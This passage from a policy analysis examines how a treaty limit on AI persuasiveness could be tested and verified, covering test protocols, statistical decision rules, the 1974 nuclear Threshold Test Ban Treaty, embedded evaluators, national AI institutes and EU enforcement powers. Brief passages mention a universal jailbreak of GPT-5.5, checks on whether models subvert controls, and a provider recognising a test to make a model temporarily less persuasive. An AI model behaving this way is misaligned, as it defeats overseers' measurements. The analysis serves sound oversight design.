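Some evidence suggests that a fixed procedure gives repeatable results. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their contest between AI and human experts, found no meaningful variation between three experiments that followed one protocol. But all three also used the same country, recruitment website and ten policy questions, and a treaty would have to cover a far wider range of conditions.

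The protocol would need to specify what participants believe beforehand. The most persuasive combinations scored 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, so they would pass a 20-point limit if tested on the general public but fail it if tested on opponents. Either audience is defensible, because results from a cross-section of the public give a government a better idea of what might happen in an election, while a test on opponents is more sensitive, since they have more room to move. Chen and colleagues recruited opponents in much this way for their second experiment, in which each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view.

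Results also depend on what participants know about AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that warnings offer some protection, so the protocol would have to state whether participants are warned. It would also have to state where they live. In the studies that Hölbling and colleagues combined, nearly all participants came from English-speaking countries, and every study recruited through an online panel. India would have little reason to accept a limit tested only on such people, but if every party tested its own citizens, the same model could be legal in one country and illegal in another.

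Testers face a similar choice with subjects. If they use a fixed public list, developers can prepare their models for it. Testers could instead draw subjects at random from a large secret pool and average the results, but an average can hide a dangerous exception. Suppose a model moves people by 8 points on each of nine subjects and by 40 on the tenth, whether to trust the election count. Its average is 11.2 points, well under a limit of 20. The parties might therefore want a separate limit for the few subjects that worry them most.

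Whether a model exceeds the limit can depend on the prompt. If the limit were 15 extra people per hundred, GPT-4.1 would be over it and Grok 4 just under with the plain prompt, and the reverse would be true with the information prompt. Using a single prompt would be simple and would treat every developer alike, but it would favour models that the prompt doesn't suit, because they would score lower. Testers could try several prompts and count the highest score, but the result would then depend on how hard they tried. Post-training and systems that pick the best of several replies raise a similar problem. A protocol that left them out would miss gains that others have already achieved, but including them would require someone to build and maintain the system that picks the replies.

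Testers would need to standardize the format and the control group too. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had people read a single message by GPT-4o instead of talking with it, the effect was 6.1 points, about 3 points less than in conversation. An AI would score lower against a control group that read one-sided cards than against one that chatted about cooking. Testers would also need to agree on the speed and length of replies, when to measure opinions again, and whether to average the shifts or count the people who changed sides.

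Each of these choices would make results easier to compare, but the test would cover only one narrow situation. A protocol for typed conversation would miss trust built up over months, as well as audio, video and images, which King says Google plans to study next. It also would not show whether people would talk to the chatbot in the first place, which AIhub calls "a high bar to clear". The parties could revise the protocol every few years to cover new formats and subjects, but each time they would have to work out again what a score of 20 means.

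## Turning an uncertain estimate into a legal limit

Even if every party accepted the same protocol, a test would give them an estimate with some error, and inspectors would still have to decide whether the system complied. They could wrongly accuse a state whose system is below the limit or wrongly clear a state whose system is above it. With a test of a given size, any change to the decision rule that makes one of these errors rarer makes the other more common.

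### Who has to prove what

Engineers face the same trade-off when they check whether a voltmeter or a sample of waste water meets a legal requirement. They call the chance of accepting something that breaks the requirement the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting something that meets it the producer's risk, according to ISO/IEC (2012). OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the intergovernmental organisation for legal measurement, covers three ways to decide. For a persuasion limit, they would work like this:

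- Simple acceptance: the system passes if the estimate is no higher than the limit.
- Guarded acceptance: it passes only if the whole confidence interval lies below the limit, so the developer has to prove compliance.
- Guarded rejection: it fails only if the whole interval lies above the limit, so the accuser has to prove a violation.

To illustrate, suppose the limit is 15 points and a test puts a system's effect at 13.9. That was the average effect of several AI models in Hackenburg and colleagues' contests with human persuaders, treated as if a single system had achieved it. The limit and the standard error of 0.75 points are invented. The 95% confidence interval is

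13.9 ± 1.96 × 0.75, or about 12.4 to 15.4 points.

The system passes under simple acceptance. But the interval contains 15, so the developer can't prove compliance and an accuser can't prove a violation.

The next table shows how often each result would occur for systems with different true effects, if the standard error stayed at 0.75.

| True effect (points) | Estimate above 15 | Whole interval above 15 | Whole interval below 15 |
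|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.4% | Under 0.1% | 76% |
| 14 | 9% | Under 0.1% | 27% |
| 15 | 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 16 | 91% | 27% | Under 0.1% |
| 17 | 99.6% | 76% | Under 0.1% |

If accusers have to prove a violation, they will fail about three times in four against a state with a 16-point system. Developers will fail just as often to prove that a lawful 14-point system complies if the burden is on them instead. Simple acceptance would be a bad basis for accusations, even if it looks like a fair compromise, because a system exactly at the limit has an even chance of failing.

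The chance of at least one false accusation also rises as inspectors test more systems. Even under guarded rejection, inspectors who tested 20 systems that were all exactly at the limit would have a 40% chance of wrongly finding at least one in violation.

The parties could require proof of compliance before anyone may run a system, and proof of a violation before anyone may accuse a state of breaking the treaty. A system like the one in the example would then stay switched off, but its owner would not count as a violator. Testers could try to settle such cases with a second, larger test, a procedure included in the standard that iTeh Standards' *Statistical methods* summarises. With two chances to find a violation, the risk of wrongly accusing a state whose system is exactly at the limit would rise from 2.5% to somewhere below 5%, unless the parties widened the intervals.

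### One population or many

The interval from 12.4 to 15.4 accounts only for chance variation in which British volunteers took part. A treaty would apply to many other people, and results in the Gemini experiments differed between India, the UK and the US.

Nobody knows how much a system's true effect varies between populations. Assume a standard deviation of 3 points. If testers use one randomly chosen population to estimate the average over all of them, the margin of error is

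1.96 × √(3² + 0.75²) ≈ 6.1 points.

The estimate of 13.9 would then be compatible with an average from about 8 to 20. Recruiting four times as many people from the same population would reduce the margin only to 5.9. Testing in ten populations, with as many people in each as in the original test, would divide the original margin by √10, to about 1.9.

At an average of 13.9, the interval would still run from 12.0 to 15.8 even then. If individual changes have the spread assumed in earlier examples, each of the ten tests would need about 2,840 people, or about 28,000 in total. Spreading the same 28,000 people over 40 populations would reduce the margin to about 1.0, and the system would pass. Recruiting a few hundred people in each of many places is therefore better than recruiting thousands in each of a few, although it may be difficult to find 40 populations where volunteers can be recruited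 reliably.

Drafters could remove most of this uncertainty by applying the limit to the average effect across ten named populations. Testers would then measure every population that counted, and the margin would fall to about 0.5 points. But the limit would not account for effects on anyone else, and developers would know exactly which populations their systems had to avoid persuading.

A limit on the average effect would also allow larger effects in the most persuadable populations. With an average of 13.9 points and a standard deviation of 3, the effect would exceed 15 points in more than a third of populations (assuming a normal distribution). To keep it below 15 in 95% of them, the average would have to be about 10. A government whose citizens are unusually easy to persuade might reasonably refuse to sign a treaty based on the average.

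### The safety margin

If developers have to prove compliance, the safety margin follows from the margin of error. The pass mark is the limit minus that margin:

- 13.5 points if one population is all that matters;
- 8.9 points if one population stands for all the others;
- 13.1 points if testers use ten populations.

The system at 13.9 fails in each case. With tests in only one country, the pass mark is 8.9, which is close to what elite debaters achieved. An agreement with a 15-point limit would then in practice ban systems about as persuasive as human experts. Developers would therefore have a good reason to pay for tests in more countries.

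The margin also depends on how much risk the parties accept. A 95% interval gives a system exactly at the limit a 2.5% chance of passing. In the one-population case, accepting a 5% chance would raise the pass mark to 13.8, and the tested system would still narrowly fail. Accepting a 10% chance would raise it to 14.0, and the system would pass. Statistics can't determine the right level of risk, which depends on how much harm an overly persuasive system would do and how much people would lose if a harmless one were banned.

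This calculation covers only errors that the parties can estimate. Testers may also have missed a method that makes the system more persuasive, such as the reply-picking that added about 3 points to a small Llama model. The parties could subtract another 2 or 3 points for undiscovered methods, but that number would be a judgement.

The verdict also changes if the law limits the effect that remains months later. The same AI would easily comply with a 15-point limit on that effect, since only 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remained in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up. If the parties reduced the limit in proportion, to about 2.2 points, it would fall within the follow-up's interval of 0.4 to 3.3, and the test would again be inconclusive. Measuring 1.9 points with the same relative precision as in the example would take about 50 times as many people as the follow-up had. Participants also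 drop out during the delay, and about 31% of the people from the three policy experiments did not re-rate their opinions.

### A model clause

A clause based on these choices might read:

1. No party shall build or run, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to build or run, an AI system whose persuasive effect exceeds 15 points.
2. Testers shall recruit adults in ten populations, drawing these by lot from a list that covers all the parties, and shall give each population equal weight.
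3. Each participant shall have one typed conversation of up to 15 minutes, with no artificial delay, about one of 20 political issues that testers draw by lot from a secret list.
4. Testers with access to the weights shall first spend 1,000 working hours, and an agreed computing budget, looking for the prompts, tools and post-training that make the system most persuasive. They shall then test the best setup on new participants.
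5. The persuasive effect is the average change in agreement on a 0–100 scale immediately after the conversation, relative to a control group that discusses an unrelated subject.
6. A system complies if the whole 95% interval for the average over populations lies below 15, and violates this clause if the whole interval lies above 15. Otherwise, testers shall repeat the test in 30 further populations and combine the results. Nobody shall run the system outside the tests until it complies.

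Each choice leaves something out:

| Element | Choice | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults in the parties' own populations, equally weighted | Children, citizens of other countries, and small groups that are much easier to persuade |
| Issues | 20 political issues | Investments, health and purchases, and a single dangerous issue whose effect disappears in the average |
| Medium | One short typed conversation | Voice, video, and trust that builds up over months |
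| Elicitation effort | 1,000 hours and a fixed budget | Anything a better-funded operator could discover |
| Outcome | Average agreement | Votes, donations, and movements in opposite directions that cancel out |
| Delay | None | Whether the change lasts, and any effect that takes time to appear |
| Decision rule | Proof of compliance before use | Lawful systems slightly below the limit, many of which would fail to prove it |

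The estimate could depend substantially on which issues are drawn. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contests, AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across just ten British policy issues. The interval in the clause should therefore also allow for variation between issues, which the calculations above leave out.

Item 4 requires new participants because the highest of several scores is usually partly luck. Suppose testers try ten setups that are all equally persuasive, measuring each with a standard error of 0.75 points. The highest score will on average be about 1.15 points too high, enough for a true effect of 13.9 to be measured as just over 15. Testing the top-scoring setup again on different people removes this bias.

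The clause covers only the largest effect that testers find with a stated amount of effort. That makes it weaker than a limit on persuasive capability itself, but the parties could at least apply it.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union spent 16 years arguing over a limit of this kind. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, neither country could test a nuclear weapon underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. (Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as an equivalent weight of TNT.)

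The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit was the result of political bargaining. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), one of the negotiators recalls that the delegations left the number to the two leaders. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, according to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993). Henry Kissinger then raised the proposal to 150 after learning overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three levels. The treaty didn't take effect until 1976, so both countries had almost two years to test larger weapons first. AI developers would have the same incentive to hurry if there were a long delay before a persuasion limit took effect.

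Each side estimated the other's yields from seismic waves, using a formula of the form

M = A + B log q + bias correction,

where M is the magnitude of the waves, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants worked out from explosions of known yield. American officials described the method as accurate to within a factor of two, so about 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

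American seismologists had derived their formula from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy, while the colder rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so the same explosion produces larger waves there. Seismologists had seen a similar problem in 1965, when the formula put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. The formula would also overestimate Soviet tests unless it was corrected for geology.

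When the treaty took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977, the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure that Soviet tests weren't underestimated. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

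The panel's caution would have made sense if the Soviet Union had been required to prove compliance. It was the wrong approach for proving a violation, because it built a safety margin into the estimate, and officials then treated the inflated estimate as evidence. OIML's guide assumes that testers correct for all recognised systematic effects before applying any decision rule. A persuasion treaty would likewise need testers to report their best estimate, with the safety margin only in the pass mark.

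Americans disagreed about what the uncertainty meant. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reports the sceptics' argument that errors of a factor of two made the treaty basically unverifiable. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blames the accusations of Soviet violations on a failure to account properly for geology. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, claims that the accusations were known to be false when officials first made them.

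The statistical evidence strongly supports the view that the Soviet Union complied with the 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the limit. The same methods gave about as many estimates above the limit for American tests. All the estimates were within the range expected if both countries had complied. This doesn't show that anyone lied, since the cautious correction could have misled officials who believed in it.

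Officials also exaggerated how much the uncertainty would help a cheat. A Defense Department witness told the Senate that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 or lower, and the chance of this happening three times in a row was about 1 in 64,000. A cheat can't predict random error, which is as likely to make a violation look larger as smaller. Systematic error is more useful to a cheat who knows about it. For example, a developer who knew that testers recruited only English speakers could make a system especially persuasive in Russian.

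The Reagan administration wanted a more direct method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole beside the bomb, the shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed accuracy within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods could do about as well if scientists calibrated the Soviet site with explosions of known yield.

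Calibration mattered because combining methods reduces only random error. If three independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of two, together they are accurate to within a factor of about 1.5, but averaging them would not remove a shared mistake about the rock. Asking participants three questions about their opinions instead of one also reduces noise, but it doesn't show how people in another country would respond.

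In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear test at the other country's site. CORRTEX reportedly put the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismographs had measured 140. The State Department declared that the test complied. This was reasonable, because a method accurate to within a factor of 1.3 can easily give such readings for a lawful test. But the United States had been much less forgiving of high Soviet readings.

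The two countries had to agree on how to verify the treaty before they could ratify it, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) explains. They negotiated a new protocol that let each take measurements at the other's test sites. The US Senate approved it unanimously in September 1990, and it came into force that year. By then, both countries had kept to the unratified limit through roughly 500 explosions.

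Two lessons for a persuasion treaty are to agree on corrections before there are any results to argue about, and to have every government run the test on its own country's systems before accusing anyone else. If American officials had publicised how often their own nuclear tests appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, the accusations would have been harder to sustain.

Because nobody could predict a new weapon's yield exactly, the two countries also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. A persuasion treaty would need a similar allowance, because developers can't measure how persuasive a system is until they have built it. A developer who found a new system slightly over the limit could report it and then delete or modify it without breaking the treaty.

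With such allowances, a measurement must exceed the legal limit by some margin to prove a violation. The Office of Technology Assessment compared this to police not fining a driver clocked at 58.7 miles per hour when the speed limit is 55. By the same standard, a nuclear test would have to measure 180 to 190 kilotons to be judged a likely violation of the 150-kiloton limit. The parties should therefore set a persuasion limit low enough that a system a point or two above it would not be especially dangerous. They could also start with a high limit that existing tests can check confidently and lower it as the tests improve, much as the Office suggested for nuclear testing.

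### Where the comparison fails

American and Soviet scientists could disagree about an explosion's yield, but they knew it had one correct value, and they had other ways to estimate it, such as chemical analysis of radioactive debris. A system's persuasive effect, however, depends on the audience. If it moves people by 18 points in one country and 12 in another, both results can be correct.

The parties would have to decide how to calculate the number that the law limits. Suppose the first country has 400 million adults and the second 100 million. The average is exactly 15 if each country counts equally, but 16.8 if each adult does. Seismologists eventually worked out how much the rock in Kazakhstan affected their measurements, but no experiment can determine whether countries or individuals should have equal weight.

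Testers could try something similar to calibration by running the same old, unchanged model in every population to see which audiences are easy to persuade. This would help them notice a badly recruited sample, but it would not give them a correction that works for every system, because systems may have different strengths. One system might do well in Britain because its English is excellent and badly in India because its Hindi is poor, while the old model does the opposite. Calibration is more reliable for explosions because those of the same size and depth have much more consistent effects in a given rock.

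In one respect, AI systems are easier to measure than nuclear explosions, which happen only once. Testers can run a saved copy of a system as often as they can afford, so random error depends mainly on their budget. But the audience may change between tests. A weapon that yields 150 kilotons will yield about the same a decade later, while an AI system that moves people by 14 points this year might move them by 8 once they have learned to distrust chatbots, or by 18 once they have come to rely on them. A state that was complying with the limit could therefore end up violating it without anyone changing the system's weights.

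## Who would run the tests

The model clause assigns "testers" many tasks but doesn't specify who would employ them. They could work for the developer, for a national AI security institute, for the existing network of such institutes, or for a new body that the treaty creates.

### The developer and its guests

The developer has at least as much access to a model as any outsider, because it holds the weights and can test the model during training. Some developers can also run large human trials. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind have tested Gemini on more than 10,000 people in three countries.

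A developer testing its own model answers to owners who lose a product if the score is too high. It could get a low score without faking anything, by making little effort to find prompts that make the model persuasive. A foreign government reading the report could not tell whether the model was unpersuasive or the developer hadn't tested it thoroughly.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, each pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), although nobody has yet set standards for evaluators' access, reporting or funding. Anthropic pays Accenture directly,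 and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

METR, the non-profit whose template for companies was discussed earlier, has a better claim to independence. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October, Anthropic gave six METR staff laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic may ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, and METR may tell readers what kind of material was removed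 and whether it agrees.

Redactions can still leave readers with little to check. METR reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That review began before the embedding programme, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A persuasion test should need fewer redactions, since a company can publish the average effect, the interval and the number of participants without revealing how it built the model.

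OpenAI announced a narrower programme with four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine one large training run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour.

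Critics think this falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of an assessor's team. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but notes that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen over time.

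None of the announced assessments is a persuasion trial. Transluce's comes closest, because *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists manipulation among the behaviours that OpenAI's tests should capture. But that review concerns how a model tends to behave rather than how far it changes people's minds.

A persuasion tester would also need a company to provide different things. The tester would mainly need the right version of the model, freedom to retrain it and a way for thousands of volunteers to talk to it. Internal messages might help too, if an engineer had mentioned an unusually persuasive prompt. A company might well refuse to let volunteers talk to an unreleased model. OpenAI has its assessors work in a secure environment on site, whereas a persuasion trial would connect the model to strangers in several countries.

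Embedded evaluators could make a developer's result more believable to the public at home, but a Chinese official would still see METR as a Californian organisation working inside a Californian company at the company's invitation.

### National institutes

The UK AI Security Institute appears to have published more research on AI persuasion than any other government body. Five of the eight researchers behind the contest between AI and human experts work there. The institute also helped build the software, and its Research Assurance Board reviewed the plans.

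A testing institute's access to unreleased models depends on the companies' cooperation. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported working with the American and British institutes to check its findings on key risks. But that cooperation can end before the checks are finished. When the British institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute was unable to verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). If a company won't wait a few more hours for experts to check a fix, it is unlikely to wait weeks for tests with volunteers unless the law requires it.

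The institute answers to the British government, which might want an ally's companies to pass or a rival's to fail. The government might also want a very persuasive system for itself, and the people who know best how to make models persuasive would already work for it.

Publishing all the data would reassure other governments, but the institute doesn't allow researchers to share transcripts with third parties. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example conversations and enough data to reproduce their results. They said they withheld the rest because transcripts often contain personal data and because anyone could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect to train a more persuasive model. Researchers have already used such conversations to train the system that picked Llama's replies, so publishing everything from a treaty test would give others material for training a model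 that exceeds the limit.

A better arrangement would be to let a few named foreign statisticians read the transcripts under supervision. The European Union does something similar when a company faces a fine under the AI Act. The company can send named outside lawyers and technical experts to read the European Commission's unredacted file, sometimes only on the Commission's premises, but they may not share its contents with the company.

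The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has run China's best-documented persuasion tests. The US government would have as much reason to doubt its results as the Chinese government would to doubt a British institute's. But if a British and a Chinese institute separately tested the same system under the same protocol and got about the same score, their agreement would be more convincing than either result alone. American and Soviet scientists did something comparable in 1988, when both measured the same nuclear explosions.

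### The network of institutes

Government institutes and offices already work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 under a different name. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member. The UK coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

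The network has run three joint testing exercises. Singapore, Japan and the UK led one that examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Members divided up the work. The EU's AI Office, for example, was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025).

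The published lists of participants in these two exercises include every member except the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. The network ran the exercises to improve testing methods, not to decide whether a product was legal. It has no power of its own over companies, and each institute answers only to its own government.

None of the three exercises appears to have measured how far a model changes people's opinions. The language exercise is still a useful precedent, because it required institutes to agree on a procedure and apply it in several languages. Testing whether a model persuades Koreans takes a few thousand Korean participants, whereas testing whether it follows safety rules in Korean takes Korean prompts and someone to judge the replies. A network has an advantage in recruiting participants, since each institute could find people in its own country, in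 their own language and under that country's research rules.

A result from all ten members would be harder to dismiss than one from Britain alone, but most members are American allies. China would probably want to join, or to run the same protocol in parallel, before accepting a verdict on a Chinese system.

### A treaty body

No international body is responsible for testing AI systems against a treaty limit. The closest equivalent is the European Commission, which acts for 27 countries. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to compel access to general-purpose AI models for evaluation, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

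*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows that access to include the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access the provider's own employees have. The provider must make sure no technical constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. In urgent cases, the European Commission may keep a model off the market while it investigates, if it has initial evidence of an infringement.

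The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging that would track what the evaluators do, which would be especially useful in persuasion trials. The provider could otherwise use the logs to see which issues the testers had drawn from their secret list, or to recognise a test in progress and make the model temporarily less persuasive.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but has no veto. Strict independence rules could exclude many of the most experienced testers, because companies keep hiring them or inviting them to run tests. The Commission also has an advisory panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission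 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The European Commission's powers probably extend to a persuasion trial. According to its summary of the law, *Article 92*, the Commission may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, and the EU's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as one of those risks. The Commission does not appear to have run such a trial yet. Its powers apply to companies that offer models in the EU, so they would not cover a system that a foreign government kept for its own use.

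A treaty body could have similar powers over every party, with staff from all of them. Rival states would have the most reason to trust its results, because Chinese and American statisticians would have worked on them together. But it would start with no laboratory, volunteers or experience, and any party that wanted to stall could argue about its budget and appointments for years.

### Experiments on people

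Whoever runs the tests has to do research on people, which inspectors of missiles and chemical plants mostly don't. An ethics committee at Oxford reviewed the work of Hackenburg and colleagues, and every participant gave informed consent. But the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Full disclosure would have spoiled the experiment, because people who know that a machine is about to try to change their opinion of a tax will be on their guard.

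Researchers usually make up for such concealment with a debriefing, in which they explain what they did and correct anything false. Debriefing is easy if testers measure opinions only once, right after the conversation. If the treaty also covers lasting change, an immediate debriefing would remove part of the effect testers want to measure months later, while a late one would leave people with false beliefs in the meantime. Testers could debrief a random half of the participants at once and the rest after the follow-up. A committee might accept that delay for an opinion about the voting age, but should refuse it for a false claim about a medicine.

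Committees would therefore influence what the limit measures. The clause calls for the most persuasive setup testers can find, and for some subjects that setup will involve lying. If a committee in one country permits invented statistics and a committee in another doesn't, the same system could get different scores. The treaty would need a common ethics standard, which would probably have to match the strictest party's rules.

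No committee should allow testers to try to persuade people to give up their savings, so testers would have to extrapolate to serious harm from stakes as low as the £1 donations. Effects on opinions may also be a poor guide to such harm. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research that found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour.

Governments may object even if volunteers don't. A foreign body that tries to change citizens' views on immigration or a border dispute is doing roughly what the treaty is supposed to prevent, although on a small scale and with permission. The results would also help anyone planning an influence operation, because they would show which arguments persuade which groups. A government could reasonably insist that its own institute recruit the participants and keep the transcripts.

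A government might also want to veto some of the issues. If officials did this after the testers had drawn the issues, they would learn what was on the test and could warn their developers. They could instead strike a fixed number of issues from a list of several hundred, well in advance, and the testers would draw from the rest. The number would have to be small, because some governments would presumably strike the issues on which their citizens are easiest to persuade.

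### The size of one round

Published studies give a rough idea of how many people a treaty test would need. Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for about 1,000 conversations per group of human persuaders. With a larger control group, that gave margins of error of about 1.5 points. Akbulut and colleagues had roughly 370 people in each condition of each experiment. A round for one system, under the model clause, might look like this:

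| Stage | Design | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of ten setups | 500 people per setup and 500 controls, in one country | 5,500 |
| Main test | 1,000 people and 1,000 controls in each of ten populations | 20,000 |
| Replacements | About 5% of participants drop out | 1,300 |
| Total | | 26,800 |

That is almost four times as many people as took part in all four experiments of the contest with human experts. The earlier estimate of 28,000 for the main test alone is higher because it assumed that opinion changes vary more. If the result were inconclusive, the clause would require 30 more populations and about 63,000 more people, bringing the total to 90,000. That is more than the 76,977 who took part in the study of 19 models by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

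Money is not the main obstacle. If participants were paid £12 an hour, as in the British experiments, and each took half an hour, paying them would cost about £160,000 for the first round and about £540,000 for both rounds together. Staff, translation and recruitment fees would add to that, but the total would be a tiny fraction of what Anthropic and Accenture expect to spend.

Time is a bigger problem. Five specialists working 40 hours a week would need five weeks to complete the 1,000 hours of elicitation. If choosing a setup took another week, and each country then recruited 100 people a day, the round would last about nine weeks, even with ethics approval already in place. The contest with human experts ran for almost seven months and involved two versions of Claude Opus.

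The supply of volunteers may be the tightest constraint. If five companies each updated a model every month, the main tests alone would take 1.2 million people a year for all 60 versions, or 120,000 in each of ten countries. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as the Prolific website, their schedule and their budget allowed, and got fewer than 7,000. Many took part several times, on different issues, for an average of 2.7 conversations each. The treaty could also allow repeat participation, but people who have taken several persuasion tests may become unusually wary or compliant.

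A more practical plan would be to give each new model a full round and each update a quick check. In a quick check, 500 people might talk to the old version and 500 to the new one. With the spread assumed earlier, testers would detect a jump of 3.5 points, like the one between two versions of GPT-4o, about four times in five. Sixty such checks a year would take 60,000 people.

### Dividing the work

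No single candidate can do the whole job well, so the parties would probably have to split it. The treaty body could write the protocol, draw the test issues, search for the most persuasive setup and calculate the score. National institutes, including China's, would recruit and debrief their own citizens. The developer would at most host the system, with logging switched off.

An institute could still help its own country's developer by recruiting stubborn volunteers. To discourage that, the treaty body could send some participants to an old, unchanged model without telling the institute which ones. Stubborn volunteers would lower the old model's score too, and the treaty body would notice the drop. The institute might still guess from the quality of the writing which model each participant had, and discard conversations in which the developer's model was persuasive. The treaty body should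 therefore register every participant before the conversation begins and count how many are missing from the results.

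## Could one state confirm that another complies?

When a government tells the other parties to a treaty that its models stay below the limit, it is making five claims at once:

1. It has declared every relevant model.
2. The copy that testers examined is the copy in use.
3. The test drew out the most the model can do.
4. Nothing anyone did after the test has made the model more persuasive.
5. The measured value is below the limit.

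All five claims have to be true. If the other parties were 90% sure of each, and their doubts were independent, they would be only about 59% sure of the whole statement (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A state trying to avoid detection can also choose which claim to make false, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that it would choose the part of the system least likely to expose it. The whole system is therefore about as reliable as its weakest part.

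Whether governments sign an agreement can depend on how well they can verify compliance, according to IAPS's page *Verification for International AI Governance*. The page summarises a report of the same name by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), which analyses several possible AI agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Much of the research on verification is about detecting very large training runs, but making a model more persuasive may not require one.

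### Finding undeclared models

The usual way to find a hidden model is to look for the chips that trained it. The largest models need thousands of specialised chips, which need a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods. A state can use five of them without the suspect's permission: satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records, financial records and whistleblowers. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two would build location tracking or automatic reporting into new chips.

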